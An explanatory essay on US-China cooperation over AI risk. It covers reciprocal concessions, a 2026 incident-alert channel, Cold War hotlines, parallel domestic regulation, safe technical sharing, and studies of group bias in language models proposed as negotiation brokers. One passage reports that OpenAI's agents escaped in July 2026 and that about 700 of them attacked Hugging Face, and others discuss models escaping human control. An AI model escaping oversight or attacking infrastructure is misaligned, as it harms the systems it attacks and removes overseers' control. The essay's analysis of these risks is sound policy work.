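Psychologists tested Osgood's idea in games. In 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had people play a simulated arms race against a programmed opponent. When the opponent made small concessions and announced its moves honestly, players cooperated more than pairs of real players did with each other. Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins reported in 1978 that Osgood's method worked with both individuals and groups, which matters because groups are usually more competitive. It is less clear how much the method improves on matching the other side's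 last move. The players also had little to lose and faced an opponent that could not plot against them.

Osgood's supporters point to 1963 as a real example. In June that year, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet government responded warmly, and by August the two countries had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning such tests. But they had been negotiating a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy's announcement, so they might have reached these agreements without it.

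An American agency could try a similar step by promising to send its Chinese counterpart a technical report on the next serious failure of an AI system it uses, whatever China does in return. The report could include enough detail for Chinese engineers to reproduce the fault. The United States would lose little if China sent nothing back. It would lose far more by unilaterally pausing a leading model, so Osgood's method suits information and testing better than limits on development.

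### The channel for AI incidents

The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 is a modest step of this kind. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly how serious an incident must be to count, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

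*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, gives three examples of incidents that would call for a warning:

- An autonomous AI system malfunctions.
- A criminal group or other non-state actor steals an advanced model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and copies spread around the world.
- A compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

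In each case, American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology. Existing lines include a hotline between the two capitals and a telephone link between the defence ministries, but the recommendations identify weaknesses in their speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and agreed emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

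A warning channel between governments that leaves companies out depends on how quickly companies report to their own officials. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have seen a coordinated attack from an American company's software and might have suspected the American government. A prompt warning could have corrected that impression, but only if OpenAI had already told the American government what had happened.

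Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two countries announced their first secure line between presidents in April 1998, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade a year later. By contrast, the line between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, carried messages dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

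In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, then declined a call from his American counterpart. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, his ministry said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials chose not to talk, perhaps to show their displeasure.

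Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent conflict, gives a more favourable account. It says crisis lines and regular defence talks contributed to stability between the United States and China, although the governments had used them imperfectly. When Crisis Group wrote this, the two countries had avoided a major incident since 2001. It also explains that they have unequal interests in reducing risk. The United States wants encounters between ships and aircraft near China to be safer, while China would prefer fewer American ships and aircraft there. A hotline that makes these encounters safer may also make it easier for the United States to continue them.

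AI incidents may divide the two governments less, since either country's models could cause one and either country could be harmed. But a government could still refuse, in protest, to take a call about one. Written alerts would reduce this problem, because an official can read one without agreeing to talk. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, not speech. An alert should include details the recipient can check, such as the internet addresses an escaped model is using, because a suspicious recipient may otherwise dismiss it as a cover story.

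Regular contact could also make a refusal less likely. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend standing talks on AI incidents that draw on the U.S. and Chinese militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

### Acting at home, in parallel

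In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the two countries can agree on binding rules with real force at present. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would regulate and test AI at home, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The two would still meet to share warnings and good practice and to learn about each other's precautions.

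Countries do not need to trust each other to agree on measures that benefit each of them even when it acts alone. Suppose a safety measure takes 6 points from the country that adopts it, but gives 8 points to that country and another 8 to its rival. The country gains 2 points by adopting it, even if the rival does nothing. Testing whether a model could help terrorists make a pathogen may be such a measure, since a government wants to protect its own citizens anyway.

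Now suppose a country gives up 10 points by adopting the measure. A country that adopts it alone ends up 2 points worse off, so governments acting only in their own interest won't adopt it, even though each country would gain 6 points if both did. A long delay in releasing a valuable model could be such a measure. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus rather than the immediate goal.

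The talks could still reduce the fear that drives a race. Sheehan argues that without information about the other side's testing, leaders will assume it is neglecting safety to get ahead. American officials cannot simply accept China's assurance that it takes a risk seriously, but they can ask detailed questions to learn whether their counterparts have thought hard about it. Their answers are weaker evidence than an inspection, because a government can understand a danger well and still ignore it. Officials with a low opinion of the other side may also give too little weight to a good answer.

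Sheehan wants to keep bargaining out of these talks, and would have the United States walk away if China offered safety measures only in return for access to chips. Sheehan thinks a reluctant concession would not produce the sustained effort that AI safety needs. But ruling out bargaining takes a useful tool away from negotiators. In arms control, each side accepted limits it disliked because the other did too, and inspectors could check the results regardless of motives.

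Parallel action also depends on each government wanting to act. China already requires developers to register and test many models, and Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how it does this without copying its censorship. Trump's opposition to robust regulation is a bigger obstacle to parallel action than distrust of China, because the plan relies on what he is willing to do at home.

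### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical work in which rivals might cooperate:

| Area | Example | A danger for the parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | A partner may hide a flaw in the method |
| **Protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident | States may shape the rules to suit themselves |
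| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build harmful systems |
| **Evaluations** | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to draw out dangerous abilities |

They judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, and a verification method can confirm a claim without making anyone's AI more capable. They based this ranking on technical risks and did not test it or weigh the benefits of each area.

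Cold War cooperation offers some support for it. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Some American officials had suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant tremors, but the hard rock at the main Soviet site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than American ones of the same size. Measuring on site helped to settle how to check the limit, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

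In the early 1960s, the United States also shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Rivals could share an AI safety technique for the same reasons if it reduced the risk of a model escaping human control and revealed little about how to build a better model.

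Few techniques improve safety without also improving capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which helps testers find out how much it can do but also improves its performance on many tasks. Sheehan particularly wants the two countries to discuss tests for dangerous abilities, which fall into one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. He suggests favouring techniques that improve safety much more than capability, for example by 25% compared with 2%, and discussing only the general approach to testing when the details are too sensitive. Leaving out the details would protect secrets but give engineers less to use.

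### A neutral sponsor

A third party could help if people reject proposals because of who made them. The Bay Area pedestrians were far more willing to call the nuclear plan fair when it came from unnamed analysts than from Gorbachev. Respondents in the six-country survey preferred UN leadership to leadership by either rival. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

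Mediators have used this advantage before. At Camp David in 1978, American officials drafted the peace terms for Egypt and Israel and revised them more than 20 times, so neither country had to accept a text written by the other. But the United States could also offer both countries aid and security. The UN has little comparable to offer the United States or China, and either can veto a binding Security Council resolution. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do most of the persuading.

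The two governments may also disagree about whether the UN is neutral. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations pushed standards that suited them through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They consider such misuse the exception, but an American official who already distrusts China could cite it as a reason to reject anything the UN drafts. Trump opposes international governance of AI whoever leads it, so choosing a neutral author cannot overcome his objection.

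A sponsor may succeed more easily with a report than with rules. Britain led the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024, and the United States and China were among the 30 countries that took part. China joined even though Britain is an American ally, so the sponsor did not have to be completely neutral. Governments were asked to help assess the evidence, and none had to give anything up.

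### AI systems as brokers

An AI system could read both sides' confidential positions and draft terms, or examine secret records and reveal only whether a developer had kept to a limit. But it may not be more neutral than a country, because models learn from text written by people, and researchers have found group bias in many of them.

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models by having each complete 2,000 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Another program classified the sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Of the 56 models that simply continued the opening words, 52 favoured "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In sentences people wrote on the web,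 the odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively.

Models trained to follow instructions or to suit users' preferences generally showed less bias, and some showed no statistically significant bias. Further training on posts by American Republicans or Democrats made models much more biased. The odds of positive sentences about "we" were 361% higher, compared with 86% before the training, and the odds of negative sentences about "they" were 550% higher, compared with 83% before. When the researchers removed positive posts about "we" and negative posts about "they" from one small model's training data, its bias stayed close to the original level or fell below it.

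A sentence about "them" is a long way from a judgement between two governments. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, came closer by measuring whose advice models follow. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Some models learned that the participants belonged to their own group, and others that they belonged to another group. The groups were an arbitrary Blue and Green, AI systems and humans, or different families of AI models. On average, models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one this often:

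| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answered at once | Model reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants with no group label** | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| **The model's own group** | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| **Another group** | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The effect is smaller than in a 1990 experiment with people, who followed a wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another group. But a correct answer from one outsider made models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group, which they then did 21.4% of the time. A broker with this flaw might stick with one side's mistake because the other side had corrected it.

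Reasoning before answering removed most of these differences, leaving only small ones between Blue and Green. A broker would have time to reason, so the right-hand column is the better guide. Labelling other participants "safety-aligned" helped less. Models followed wrong answers from participants with that label 19.6% of the time, so a false credential could mislead them.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found larger effects with a different design. They gave three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, fictional personalities and showed them answers from two other agents, one with a similar personality and one with a different one. When both agents gave wrong answers to questions from a difficult general test, GPT-4o adopted the similar agent's answer more often. The gap was 4.3 percentage points when the two agents differed least in their similarity to the model,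 and 20.8 when they differed most. In the latter case, GPT-4o was right 87% of the time if the similar agent gave the correct answer, and 58% if the dissimilar agent did.

Similarity may explain this bias without a sense of group membership, as in the coin-toss experiments with people. Expertise may also play a part. In Lei and colleagues' sample question, the model plays a software engineer, the similar agent is a data scientist, and the dissimilar agent is an artist who prefers intuition to analysis. A fair judge might give the data scientist more weight on a technical question. Hiding the personalities brought the bias close to zero, and telling the model to ignore who was speaking also reduced it substantially.

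These results suggest that a broker should receive drafts without their authors' names and reason before comparing them. The two governments could also run the broker twice on the same drafts with names attached, swapping the names the second time. If its verdict changed, that would show favouritism.

Passing that test would not make the broker acceptable to both sides. A Chinese official might suspect an American model of a hidden preference that the names in the test do not trigger, and an American might suspect a Chinese one. Models might also favour AI, which would be a problem in a broker for rules that restrict AI. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models that answered at once followed wrong answers 17.4% of the time when they came from other AI systems and 11.8% when they came from humans. Both governments would need to inspect the model and its training before relying on it, which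 again raises the problem of verifying what an AI system does.
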